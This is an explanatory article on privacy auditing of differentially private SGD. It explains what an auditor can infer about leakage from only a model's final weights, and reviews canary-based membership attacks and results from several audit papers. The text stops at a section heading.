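# Auditing only the last iterate of a differentially private training run: what an auditor can and cannot infer

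## What does a privacy audit measure, and what changes when only the final weights are visible?

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single record in the data behind it. To train machine-learning models on sensitive data with this protection, developers usually use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds random noise to each training update. A proof then gives an upper limit on the leakage, even to an attacker who has seen the model after every update.

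A privacy audit gives a lower bound on leakage. The auditor attacks the training procedure, counts the attack's successes, and calculates the least leakage that could explain them. Real attackers rarely see the full history of training, because a developer who publishes a model normally releases only its final weights, the numbers that define the trained model, and keeps or deletes the earlier versions. Auditors who work from the final weights alone have often found much less leakage than the proven limit allows. This may be because the final weights leak less than the full history, or because nobody has yet found the best attack.

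### The guarantee

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's randomness, with the datasets held fixed. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference to the distribution of outputs. With δ = 0, the record's presence can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) call the worst-case implications of a value like ε = 8 "dubious". The small constant δ allows rare outcomes to exceed the limit set by ε. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

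"Differ in one record" has more than one meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the auditing literature, distinguishes adding or removing a record, exchanging one record for another, and replacing a record with a special blank. An exchange is one removal plus one addition, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee when defined by exchange. Measured and proven values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definition. Adding or removing a record is the usual choice for DP-SGD and the one used from here on.

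The definition can also be read as a limit on attacks, and auditing depends on this reading. Suppose an attacker knows the algorithm and every record except one, sees the output, and has to guess whether that record was in the data. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write the guarantee as a limit on this attacker's true positive rate, which is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can detect the record in at most 2.7% of the cases in which it is present.

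One deployed example is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start and whose weights anyone can download. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a text that appears in two sequences counts as two records. The guarantee is therefore weaker than these figures suggest for a person whose details appear on many pages.

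### One update of DP-SGD, and a hundred thousand

Training starts from initial weights θ₀ and repeats the same kind of update T times. In the version that Modi and colleagues set out, one update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / qn) × [ Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; x), C) + Zₜ ], with Zₜ drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

The sum runs over the records x in the current batch, n is the size of the dataset, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The gradient ∇ℓ(θₜ; x) is the direction in which the model's error on record x rises fastest, so subtracting it slightly reduces that error.

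Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C: clip(g, C) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖). Without clipping, an unusual record could move the weights arbitrarily far, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The noise multiplier σ is therefore the ratio of the noise's standard deviation in any one direction to the largest contribution a single record can make.

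The batch is also random. Under Poisson sampling, each record enters each batch independently with probability q, and a record left out of a batch has no direct effect on that step. An attacker who cannot tell which steps used the record must allow for the possibility that any given step did not, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. This gain, called amplification by subsampling, requires the batches to stay secret and depends on how they are sampled. Many developers shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches because that runs faster. Modi and colleagues note that it is common to report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway, although the theorem behind it does not apply to shuffled batches.

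The proof uses composition to get from one update to a whole run. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes composition as a sequence of mechanisms in which the first produces an output y₁, the second takes the data and y₁ and produces y₂, and so on. The composed mechanism outputs the entire list. In DP-SGD, the list is θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T, every iterate of the run. Each step's guarantee holds whatever weights it starts from, so the proof can treat the previous weights as known and add up the privacy loss step by step. Software called a privacy accountant computes the sum.

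The proof works for any model because it treats the earlier weights as known, so it doesn't have to track how later updates change the effect of an earlier one. A record that enters the batch at step 10 shifts θ₁₁. Whether that shift has grown, faded or vanished by step 10,000 depends on the shape of the loss, which is complicated for a neural network. Annamalai and colleagues explain the all-iterates assumption by saying "we do not know how to prove DP guarantees otherwise". That is slightly too broad, since proofs exist for some restricted losses, but it is fair for deep learning. VaultGemma's privacy accounting composed 100,000 updates, so its guarantee would still hold if Google had published all 100,000 intermediate models.

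### How an audit runs

The standard procedure trains many models. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) formalises it in roughly this way.

1. The auditor fixes a dataset D and a canary x, a record chosen because its presence should be easy to detect. An image with a deliberately wrong label is a typical canary.
2. The auditor trains a number of models on D and a number on D plus x, with fresh noise each time.
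3. A scoring rule turns each result into one number. If the auditor sees only the final model, the score might be the negative of its loss on the canary: a model that has learned the wrong label will have an unusually low loss there.
4. A threshold turns the score into a guess. Scores above it count as "the canary was in".
5. The auditor counts two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate α is the share of canary-free models that the attack flags, and the false negative rate β is the share of models trained on the canary that it misses.
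6. Since the counts come from a finite number of runs, the auditor replaces both rates with upper confidence limits, and then computes the smallest ε compatible with them.

For the last step, rearranging the definition gives

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α), 0 }

Suppose the upper limits are α = 5% and β = 74%, so the attack catches the canary only about a quarter of the time but raises few false alarms. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the second term is ln(0.26/0.05), or about 1.65. No algorithm with a smaller ε could have allowed those error rates, so the audit certifies ε ≥ 1.65 at the stated confidence, provided the auditor did not pick the threshold using the same scores.

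According to Annamalai and colleagues, audits of this type need thousands, sometimes millions, of observations for reasonable confidence intervals. Other designs reduce the computation by planting many canaries in a single training run and counting how many the attacker guesses correctly, but so far they have given looser bounds for DP-SGD.

Auditors use this lower bound in two ways. If it exceeds the ε that the developer claims, the code or the proof contains an error, and audits have found real bugs this way. Otherwise, it serves as an estimate of leakage under the conditions of the attack. The estimate is one-sided because, as Dorseuil and colleagues point out, a more powerful attack on the same algorithm could always reveal more.

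### Trade-off functions and Gaussian differential privacy

The formula above uses a single pair of error rates, and so throws information away. An attacker can move the threshold and exchange false alarms for misses, and a full description of privacy has to cover every such exchange. Dong and colleagues define the trade-off function of two distributions P and Q as

T(P, Q)(α) = the lowest false negative rate of any test whose false positive rate is at most α

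Here P and Q are the output distributions without and with the record. If they are identical, no test can beat random guessing and the function is the straight line 1 − α. The more the record changes the output distribution, the further the curve falls below that line, so a higher curve means more privacy.

One family of curves matters more than the others. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling its two output distributions apart is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a number came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by μ. The curve for that test is

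G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dong and colleagues regard μ ≤ 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, and μ = 3 as basically non-private, since an attacker can then hold both error rates at 7%. To convert μ into the older notation, fix δ and solve

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

for ε. There is no closed form, but repeated halving of an interval finds the answer quickly. The ε values below are those that Kulynych and Honkela tabulate; the error rates follow from the Gaussian curve.

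| μ | Both error rates, when equal | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 31% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 23% | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 16% | 10 | 13 |

Across each row, the same protection gets a different ε as δ changes. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) warns that a reporting party can exploit this by choosing the δ that makes ε look small. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The paper also shows that, for one published image-classification setup, the full curve limits an attacker with a 10% false positive rate to a 61% true positive rate, while the ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone guarantees only a limit of 99.95%.

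μ is useful to auditors because they can estimate it from error rates they can observe, using μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β). The 5% and 74% from the earlier example give μ ≥ 1.0, which corresponds to ε = 4.4 in the table. The direct formula gives 1.65 from the same experiment. On the Gaussian curve with μ = 1, the direct formula would reach 4.4 at a threshold with a false positive rate of about one in two million, and no auditor trains enough models to observe events that rare. With the Gaussian method, auditors measure error rates in the middle of the curve and extrapolate to the tail.

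The higher figure therefore depends on the assumption that the true curve is Gaussian. This assumption is well supported for DP-SGD when all iterates are visible, because Gomez and colleagues found that a Gaussian curve fitted the accountant's curve almost exactly in the deployments they examined. That finding may not hold for the distribution of the final weights, which no accountant computes for a neural network.

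Gaussian privacy also makes composition simple. If a record takes part in every update, each update masks a contribution of length at most C with noise of standard deviation σC, which gives μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. Dong and colleagues prove that μ values compose as the square root of the sum of their squares, so T updates together give μ = √T/σ. For example, 400 updates with σ = 20 give μ = 1.

By the same arithmetic, most of VaultGemma's protection comes from random batches, which hide when a sequence was used. Its noise multiplier is 0.614. If an attacker knew that a given sequence had entered one particular batch, that update alone would have μ = 1/0.614, or 1.63, which the conversion formula turns into an ε of about 11 at the model's own δ. The guarantee for all 100,000 updates together is ε = 2.0.

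### What the auditor sees and what the auditor plants

Papers on auditing often describe attacks as "white-box" or "black-box". Modi and colleagues are right to complain that authors use these terms inconsistently, because the terms conflate two separate choices.

Audits differ in what the auditor can see. Some give the auditor all the iterates. In the hidden-state setting, the auditor sees the final weights but no earlier ones. In a more restricted setting, the auditor can only query the final model and read its answers. The term "hidden state" is not used consistently. *Beyond Membership* (2025), a study of audits in which one record replaces another, uses it for both a score computed from the change in the weights, θ_T − θ₀, and a score computed from the model's outputs.

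The other choice is what the auditor may plant. An input-space canary is a training example, such as the mislabelled image, which passes through the ordinary training code. A gradient-space canary is a vector of length at most C, chosen by the auditor, which modified training code adds directly to the sum whenever the canary is included. Annamalai and colleagues add a third option, in which the auditor designs the entire dataset. Any of these can be combined with any level of visibility. For example, an auditor can insert gradients and see only the final weights, or plant one image and see every iterate.

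No attacker outside the developer's own team could insert a gradient by hand, but Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, defend the practice on the ground that the privacy accounting does not depend on the actual records. The proof treats each update as a noisy sum of arbitrary vectors of length at most C, so its guarantee already covers any such vector the auditor inserts. The audit is therefore a fair test of the proof, but it may overstate the risk to a person who contributes an ordinary photograph, because it remains an open question whether any real record would produce such vectors.

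"Hidden" should not suggest an ignorant attacker. In the hidden-state audits of Cebere and colleagues, the auditor knows

- the architecture and the loss function,
- the initial weights θ₀,
- every record in the dataset apart from the canary,
- which records went into which batch.

Only the intermediate models and the noise are secret. The attacker is given the rest because differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever else the attacker knows, and because this isolates the effect of hiding the intermediate models. Nearly all the proofs assume the initial weights are known, and Cebere and colleagues report that drawing them at random by two common schemes made little difference to their results.

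Known batches matter much more. They remove amplification by subsampling, so the right comparison for such an audit is the proven limit calculated without amplification. For a model like VaultGemma, the limits with and without amplification would be very far apart. An auditor who knows the batches and gets a bound above the published ε has not disproved the published guarantee, because that guarantee assumes the batches are secret.

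### Four quantities in a fixed order

Modi and colleagues define the true ε of an algorithm, at a given δ, as the smallest value for which the guarantee holds over all neighbouring datasets and all possible attacks. Nobody can compute it directly for a neural network, and it depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the whole list of iterates, it is the true all-iterates ε. If the output is θ_T alone, it is the true last-iterate ε. Together with the audit's figure and the accountant's, this makes four numbers:

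last-iterate audit bound ≤ true last-iterate ε ≤ true all-iterates ε ≤ accountant's bound

The middle inequality follows from a property called post-processing. Dong and colleagues prove that if two distributions go through the same procedure, deterministic or random, the results are at least as hard to tell apart as the originals at every false positive rate. Deleting θ₁ to θ_T₋₁ from the list is such a procedure, so the final weights are no easier to distinguish than the full trajectories for any pair of neighbouring datasets. This includes the worst-case pair, so hiding the intermediate models cannot make privacy worse.

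Post-processing also gives the left-hand inequality. The auditor's score is a function of the final weights and the guess is a function of the score, so neither can separate the two cases better than the weights can. The auditor has also tried only one dataset, one canary and one attack, while the true ε is a maximum over all of them. Because the error rates are estimates, the left-hand inequality holds only with the audit's stated confidence, and only if the calculation behind that confidence is sound. The right-hand inequality is the accountant's theorem. It holds if the code implements the algorithm in the theorem, including how it samples batches.

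All four numbers must refer to the same δ, the same notion of neighbouring datasets, the same knowledge of the batches and the same kind of canary. The kind of canary is easier to overlook. An audit with inserted gradients gives a lower bound on the true ε for an adversary who can insert gradients. The true ε may be lower for an adversary limited to training examples, and the audit does not bound it from below unless some example could have produced those gradients. A lower bound found with a planted example also holds for adversaries who can insert any gradient of length at most C, including one that depends on the current weights as a real record's does, because the example's contribution to each update is itself such a gradient.

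The middle link can be an equality, and a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which Dong and colleagues restate, gives the exact condition. The theorem is the converse of post-processing. For a given pair of datasets, the final weights reveal as much about the canary as the whole trajectory exactly when some random procedure could take the final weights and generate a trajectory with the right distribution, without being told whether the canary was in the data. If no such procedure exists, at least some attackers lose something when the developer withholds the intermediate models.

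Suppose an audit of the final weights gives ε ≥ 1 and the accountant's bound is 8. The true last-iterate value could be anywhere from 1 to 8. Cebere and colleagues say such a gap could mean that the attack is suboptimal or that the upper bound is not tight. The bound could be loose for two reasons. It may overstate the leakage even to someone who sees every iterate, or it may be accurate for that person while the final weights leak less. Only the second reason reflects extra privacy from hiding the intermediate models.

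Loose accounting is the easiest explanation for a gap to rule out. According to Gomez and colleagues, modern numerical accountants for DP-SGD match audits in which the adversary sees everything and designs the whole dataset so closely that their figures can be treated as exact. This applies to Poisson sampling. For shuffled batches, Annamalai and colleagues name the lack of a tight analysis as one of the main obstacles to better audits, so a gap in that setting may have little to do with hidden iterates.

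Telling a weak attack from real extra privacy is harder, because both produce high error rates and a low bound. An auditor who uses ordinary photographs may also get a low figure because those photographs happen to protect the canary, when another dataset would not. By the definition of differential privacy, that is a weak audit, since the guarantee covers the algorithm's worst case, although a developer who will only ever train on those photographs might disagree. An auditor can, however, hold the dataset, the canary and the batches fixed and change only what is visible, running the attack once with every iterate and once with the final weights alone.

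## How much information does an auditor lose without the intermediate models?

An auditor can recover the noisy update between two successive iterates by subtracting one from the other. With only the initial and final weights, the auditor can recover only the sum of all the updates. Summing usually, but not always, loses information, and a simple Gaussian model shows how much is lost.

### A test for every update

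Suppose the auditor knows the batches and every record except the canary, as in the hidden-state audits described above. Suppose also that the canary's clipped gradient always has length C and the same direction. An auditor who has all the iterates can then process each update in three steps.

1. Multiply θₜ − θₜ₊₁ by qn/η, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients plus the noise Zₜ.
2. Recompute the other records' gradients at θₜ, which is visible, and subtract them.
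3. Measure what remains along the canary's direction, in units of C.

This leaves one number per update,

yₜ = b × aₜ + σξₜ

where b is 1 if the canary is in the dataset and 0 if it is not, aₜ is 1 if the schedule assigns the canary to step t and 0 otherwise, and ξₜ is standard normal noise. The noise in all other directions is independent of the canary, so the auditor loses nothing by ignoring it.

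At a step with aₜ = 1, the auditor has to tell N(0, σ²) from N(1, σ²), which gives μ = 1/σ. To combine the steps, the auditor adds up their log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each yₜ is with the canary than without it. The total is

Σ aₜ(yₜ − ½) / σ²

Steps without the canary drop out. If the schedule uses the canary m times, the best test depends only on the sum of those m values of yₜ. The sum has mean m or 0 and standard deviation σ√m, so

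μ (all iterates) = √m / σ

Composition gives the same value for m updates. The accountant's bound therefore has no slack against this auditor.

### A test of the total alone

The last-iterate auditor needs a further assumption, because step 2 requires weights that are now hidden. Let the other records' gradients be the same whatever the weights are. They then do not react to the canary, and the auditor can subtract their total from θ_T − θ₀. What remains is y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T. The canary still contributes m or 0, but the noise now comes from all T steps, so the standard deviation is σ√T and

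μ (last iterate) = m / (σ√T)

*Beyond Membership* uses the same mean and variance for a dataset in which every record other than the canary contributes a zero gradient.

If the canary enters every step, m equals T and both auditors get √T/σ. The sum of the updates, which the all-iterates auditor would have calculated anyway, is a sufficient statistic, so once it is known, the individual values carry no further information about b. Given a total S, the yₜ scatter around S/T in a way that depends on σ and T but not on the canary. Anyone could therefore simulate a plausible trajectory from the final weights without knowing whether the canary was in the data, which is Blackwell's condition for the final weights to be as informative as the trajectory.

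Now let the canary enter only once every k steps, so that T = mk. Substituting this into the formula gives

μ (last iterate) = √m / (σ√k) = μ (all iterates) / √k

The canary's contribution to the total is unchanged, but the k − 1 steps between consecutive insertions add noise to the total. An auditor with all the iterates can ignore those steps.

Cebere and colleagues audited neural networks on three schedules for which the accountant gives the same ε: 250 updates with the canary in every one, 1,250 with the canary in every fifth, and 6,250 with the canary in every twenty-fifth. In the Gaussian model, a noise multiplier of 15.8 gives the all-iterates auditor μ = 1 on each schedule, which corresponds to ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last-iterate auditor gets the following values.

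| Canary enters every | Updates | μ from the last iterate | Both error rates, when equal | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step | 250 | 1 | 31% | 4.38 |
| 5 steps | 1,250 | 0.45 | 41% | 1.76 |
| 25 steps | 6,250 | 0.2 | 46% | 0.73 |

For a fixed T, doubling the number of insertions doubles the last-iterate μ but multiplies the all-iterates μ by only √2. If a canary enters only once, at the first step, the last-iterate μ is 1/(σ√T), which shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Cebere and colleagues give this case as an example in which hiding the iterates amplifies privacy, because with constant gradients ε falls in proportion to 1/√T.

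### Later gradients may carry the canary forward

The factor √k depends on the assumption that the other gradients do not change when the canary shifts the weights. In a neural network they do change, which may cancel the shift or enlarge it. This does not affect an auditor who sees every iterate, because that auditor can recompute every gradient from the weights. For an auditor who sees only the last iterate, changes in later gradients can matter more than the noise.

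How much the auditor loses depends on whether later updates shrink or amplify the canary's displacement. Suppose the canary enters once, at the first of 1,000 steps, and each later update multiplies any existing displacement along the canary's direction by a factor r. With r = 1, the earlier result holds and μ is about 0.03/σ. With r = 0.99, the displacement shrinks by 1% a step while each step adds fresh noise, and μ is practically zero. With r = 1.1, the displacement grows so fast that later noise cannot fully hide it, and μ stays at about 0.42/σ however long training continues. Real training could not sustain that growth indefinitely, because clipping limits how far each batch can move the model. But the definition of DP-SGD allows gradients that amplify a displacement for a while.

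According to Cebere and colleagues, this is why the accountant cannot count the noise that accumulates between insertions as added privacy. An inserted gradient might bias the genuine gradients that follow it. The accountant can use only the post-processing property, which ensures that later steps do not make privacy worse but does not show that they improve it.

So the √k rule assumes that the canaries don't affect the rest of training. An audit of a real network could give a result above or below the rule's prediction.

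### Six attackers in 2021

The question of how much an auditor loses by seeing only the final weights goes back to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021). In that paper, Nasr, Song and colleagues tested which of the powers that the privacy proof grants an attacker are useful. They trained small networks on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and on shopping records (Purchase), with proven ε between 1 and 10, and attacked them in six settings that gave the attacker progressively more power.

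| Attack | What the attacker plants | What the attacker sees | Reported lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | An ordinary record | The final model's answers | 0.31 at proven ε = 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Static poisoning | One record crafted in advance | The final model | Slightly below the next row |
| Intermediate poisoning | The same crafted record | Every model | 0.25 at proven ε = 2 (Purchase) |
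| Adaptive poisoning | A new crafted record at each step | Every model | 0.37 at proven ε = 2 (Purchase) |
| Gradient | A gradient | Every model | 0.3 at proven ε = 1 |
| Malicious dataset | A gradient and the whole dataset | Every model | 3.6 at proven ε = 4 |

The step from static to intermediate poisoning is the only one that changes just what the attacker can see, and Nasr and colleagues found that seeing the intermediate models helped only slightly. They called this surprising and concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. The Gaussian model suggests that the small gain reflects the attacker's score more than the information in the trajectory. That score was the average or maximum of the canary's loss over all the intermediate models. The loss at step t reflects everything up to step t, so successive losses largely repeat one another, and the attacker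 never isolated a single noisy update.

Their gradient attacker did isolate the updates. It chose weights that ordinary training hardly moved, pushed them in alternating directions, and looked for the pattern in the difference between each model and the next. The resulting estimate of 0.3 is still low against a proven ε of 1, although the paper describes the attack as almost tight.

Part of the shortfall is statistical. Nasr and colleagues repeated most attacks 1,000 times, and with that many trials an auditor can certify no more than ε = 5.60, even with a perfect attack. Statistical uncertainty lowers the bound further for weaker attacks. The API attack on CIFAR-10 had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The ratio of these rates corresponds to an ε of about 2.1, but the certified value was only 0.31 after accounting for the uncertainty in such small rates. Even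 this attack took 3,000 GPU-hours across the three datasets.

The malicious-dataset attack nearly reached the proven limit, but it used 1,000,000 repetitions and an unusually favourable setup. The attacker chose data that the initial model already labelled perfectly, so the other records contributed no gradient. The attacker also set the learning rate to zero (at the steps without the canary, according to Cebere and colleagues) so that noise could not change the model. In the Gaussian model, this removes the noise that separates the two auditors, and √k disappears from the formula. Cebere and colleagues fix the learning rate in their own audits to exclude such cases.

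Nasr and colleagues concluded that the proof is tight for an attacker with every power the proof allows, but that a substantial gap remains for realistic attackers. They thought better attacks were unlikely to close the gap entirely.

### Tight with every update, loose with the final model

Two years later, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) asked in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* whether the proof is tight only for such contrived datasets. They built their main audit on the per-update test. At each step they drew two batches, added a canary gradient to one, added noise to both, and took the dot product of each noisy gradient sum with the canary. The canary was C in one coordinate and zero in the rest. After rescaling, the dot products follow N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it, as in the Gaussian model.

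Since every update yields a fresh pair of scores, two training runs were enough. The team used the trade-off curve of the actual mechanism to estimate the privacy loss of a single step, then composed the steps to estimate ε for the whole run. On a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 8 and 79% accuracy, the estimate was 5.80 with standard Clopper–Pearson confidence limits and 7.09 with a Bayesian credible interval. At a proven ε of 4, the estimates were 3.40 and 3.73. Shopping records and random pixels with random labels gave similar results, so the estimates' closeness to the proven ε did not depend on a contrived dataset.

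The change in statistical method accounts for much of the improvement over the 2021 results. The older direct formula, applied to the same kind of CIFAR-10 scores, gave an ε of only 3.63 when the proven ε was 8. In the worst-case setting of 2021, Nasr and colleagues found that the direct formula needed 100 million observations to reach the proven ε, while the Gaussian method needed about 1,000.

This audit could not have measured the leakage of the final weights, even in principle, because the canary never affects them. In the published algorithm, the auditor scores the update that contains the canary and then discards it, and training always continues from the canary-free update. That is legitimate in the all-iterates setting, where composition combines the steps.

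The team therefore ran a separate audit for the final model. They trained 1,000 networks with a planted image and 1,000 without it, and scored each network by its confidence in the planted label. The planted image was either blank or mislabelled. At a proven ε of 8, the best result on CIFAR-10 was about 1.6. A smaller network on the same data and a network trained on the shopping records gave much lower values, and the random dataset gave nothing above zero.

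Later work set out to explain the fall from 7.09 to 1.6, but several things changed at once. The auditor lost the intermediate models, planted an image instead of inserting a gradient, and used a loss-based score instead of measuring the update directly. The paper adds that the effect of random batches is hard to separate from the effect of seeing only the final model.

Two other experiments narrow the possible explanations for the fall. When the auditor planted an example but could still see every update, the bounds for the larger network stayed nearly tight up to a proven ε of about 10. Planting an example is therefore not enough to explain the fall, although in this experiment the auditor could craft a new example for the current weights at each step, and used only the first 250 of 2,500 updates. In the second experiment, the final-model attack on networks trained with clipping but no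 noise gave bounds between 23.4 and 41.0, where the maximum possible with that number of models was 44.0. The loss-based score can thus detect the canary in the final weights very reliably when there is no noise. With noise, the low result could mean either that the information is gone or that this score no longer detects it.

At least part of the gap in 2023 was due to a weak attack, since later attacks on the final model did much better. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, reached an audited ε of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, at a proven ε of 10, by using specially chosen initial weights and training on 1,000 records. Cebere and colleagues got close to the proven limit with gradients planned before training.

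### The same canaries, seen both ways

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a controlled comparison. In federated learning, users' devices compute updates on their own data and a server combines them into a shared model, so the protected record is everything one user contributes. The researchers added 1,000 artificial users, each submitting a random direction scaled to the clipping length. In a model with millions of weights, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another and to the real updates, so each artificial user serves as a nearly independent canary and one training run is enough for the audit.

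To audit the final model, the team measured the cosine of the angle between each canary and the final weights. For canaries left out of training, these cosines follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of weights. The team fitted a second normal distribution to the cosines for the canaries used in training, and calculated ε from the two distributions. To audit all the iterates, they measured the cosine between each canary and every round's update, and kept the largest. They used another 1,000 unused canaries as the reference for this audit.

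Their main experiment trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Training took 2,048 rounds, and each user took part in exactly one. In the Gaussian model, m = 1 and k = 2,048, so hiding the iterates should divide μ by about 45. The last column below applies that rule to the noise levels in the experiment.

| Proven ε | Estimate from all iterates | Estimate from the final model | Final-model ε by the √k rule |
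|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The rule ignores momentum and the real users' updates, so the agreement in the first row is probably partly luck. The differences in the other two rows are not much larger than the expected sampling error. When Andrew and colleagues simulated a single noisy sum with a million dimensions and 1,000 canaries, their estimates of a true ε of 1 had a standard deviation of 0.14. For these canaries, accumulated noise is enough to explain why the final model appears so much more private. The team also let each canary take part two, four or eight times, and the final-model estimates rose sharply, as the formula m/(σ√T) predicts.

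These figures are estimates, not lower bounds, and one of them, 382, exceeds the proven limit of 300. The formal 95% lower bounds from the same canaries are far smaller. In the first row, they are 1.11 for the final model and 6.24 for all iterates, which is the most the method could certify from that many canaries.

The all-iterates estimate is also weak at high noise, at 2.69 against a proven value of 30. The proof assumes that the attacker knows which round a user joined. The attack instead uses the largest of 2,048 noisy values, and at this noise level chance alone produces values almost as large as a real canary's. The last-iterate auditor doesn't need to know the round, because in the Gaussian model the total is the same whichever round the canary joined. Some of the difference between the two columns therefore depends on what the attacker knows about the schedule. The gap also narrows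 with more noise for the character-recognition model that the team audited. At a proven ε of 33.8, the all-iterates and last-iterate estimates were 17.9 and 1.20, but at 12.0 they were 1.50 and 0.74.

Andrew and colleagues argue that a low estimate fairly measures the final model's privacy if the attack is strong or even optimal, but they leave open when one could prove that the attack is that strong. This condition matters because of how the canaries were designed. A canary in a random direction in millions of dimensions barely disturbs the other users' updates, so the experiment nearly satisfies the assumption behind the √k rule by design and could not have detected a canary that later updates amplify.

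## Can planted gradients be detected in the final weights?

In the final-model audits of 2023, the auditor planted an image and looked for its effect on the loss. Cebere and colleagues also let the auditor see only the final weights, but planted gradients instead of images. The auditor chooses the whole sequence of gradients before training starts, so the sequence cannot depend on the hidden weights. They attacked complete training runs, whereas the gradient audit of 2023 scored single updates.

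### Two weaknesses of planted examples

The gradient of a planted example may be shorter than the clipping norm C. Clipping does not lengthen short gradients, so such an example moves the model less than the privacy accounting allows for, while the noise stays the same. If its gradient had length C/2 throughout training, μ would halve, which alone would cut the best possible ε in the experiments below from 24 to about 10. Cebere and colleagues found that the length of their planted example's gradient changed during training and differed between architectures. In a small convolutional network, it was shorter at the start of training than in a ResNet, a deeper image classifier. To tune C to match, an auditor would need to see the gradients, which the hidden-state setting rules out.

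The loss is also an indirect score. A low loss on the example suggests that the model trained on it, but the loss depends on everything else the model has learned too. Without the intermediate weights, the auditor doesn't know which gradients the example produced, so can't look for their trace in the final weights. But an auditor who inserted the gradient knows its direction and can measure how far the weights moved that way.

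### Which weight to push

Both of the paper's attacks plant the same gradient every time, with its full length C in a single weight and zero in all the others. The score is the change in that weight from its initial to its final value.

One attack picks the weight at random, and the other first simulates the training without noise or clipping, then picks the weight with the smallest total movement over all the steps. The auditor can run this simulation because they know the initial weights, the other records and the batches. Cebere and colleagues also tried simulating with noise, and ranking weights by their net change at the end, but neither worked as well.

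With C = 1, a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 128 and a noise multiplier of 4, each insertion shifts the chosen weight by 0.01/128, or about 0.00008. After 250 insertions the shift is about 0.02, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.005. The ratio of shift to noise is 3.95, which equals √250/4, the μ for an auditor who sees every iterate. Whether the attack reaches this value depends on how the real gradients affect the same weight.

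Real gradients do no harm if they push the weight equally with and without the canary, because they then move all the scores equally. The attack suffers if the push varies from run to run, or if the canary changes the real gradients so that they pull the weight back. Both effects should be small where the real gradients are small. Cebere and colleagues estimate the typical size of the real gradients at a weight as C times the batch size divided by the number of weights p. That is too low for a gradient spread evenly over the network, because each entry of a vector of length C with p equal entries is C/√p. The table uses the corrected figure and assumes that every real gradient has length C.

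| Network | Weights | Batch size | Real push per step, unrelated signs | Real push per step, all signs equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 62,006 | 128 | 0.05 C | 0.5 C |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 11,173,962 | 128 | 0.003 C | 0.04 C |
| Small network, Housing | 68 | 400 | 2.4 C | 49 C |

The correction doesn't change the paper's explanation. In the two image networks, the canary's push of C outweighs the real gradients even if they all point the same way. Shifting one of 62,006 weights by 0.02 also barely changes the loss, so the real gradients barely change in response. In the 68-weight network, the real gradients push a randomly chosen weight harder than the canary does, and moving that weight probably changes the model's predictions enough to change the real gradients.

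The simulation solves this by finding a weight that the real gradients barely change. In that coordinate, ordinary data have almost the same effect as the contrived 2021 dataset, in which the other records contributed no gradient.

### Insertion at every step

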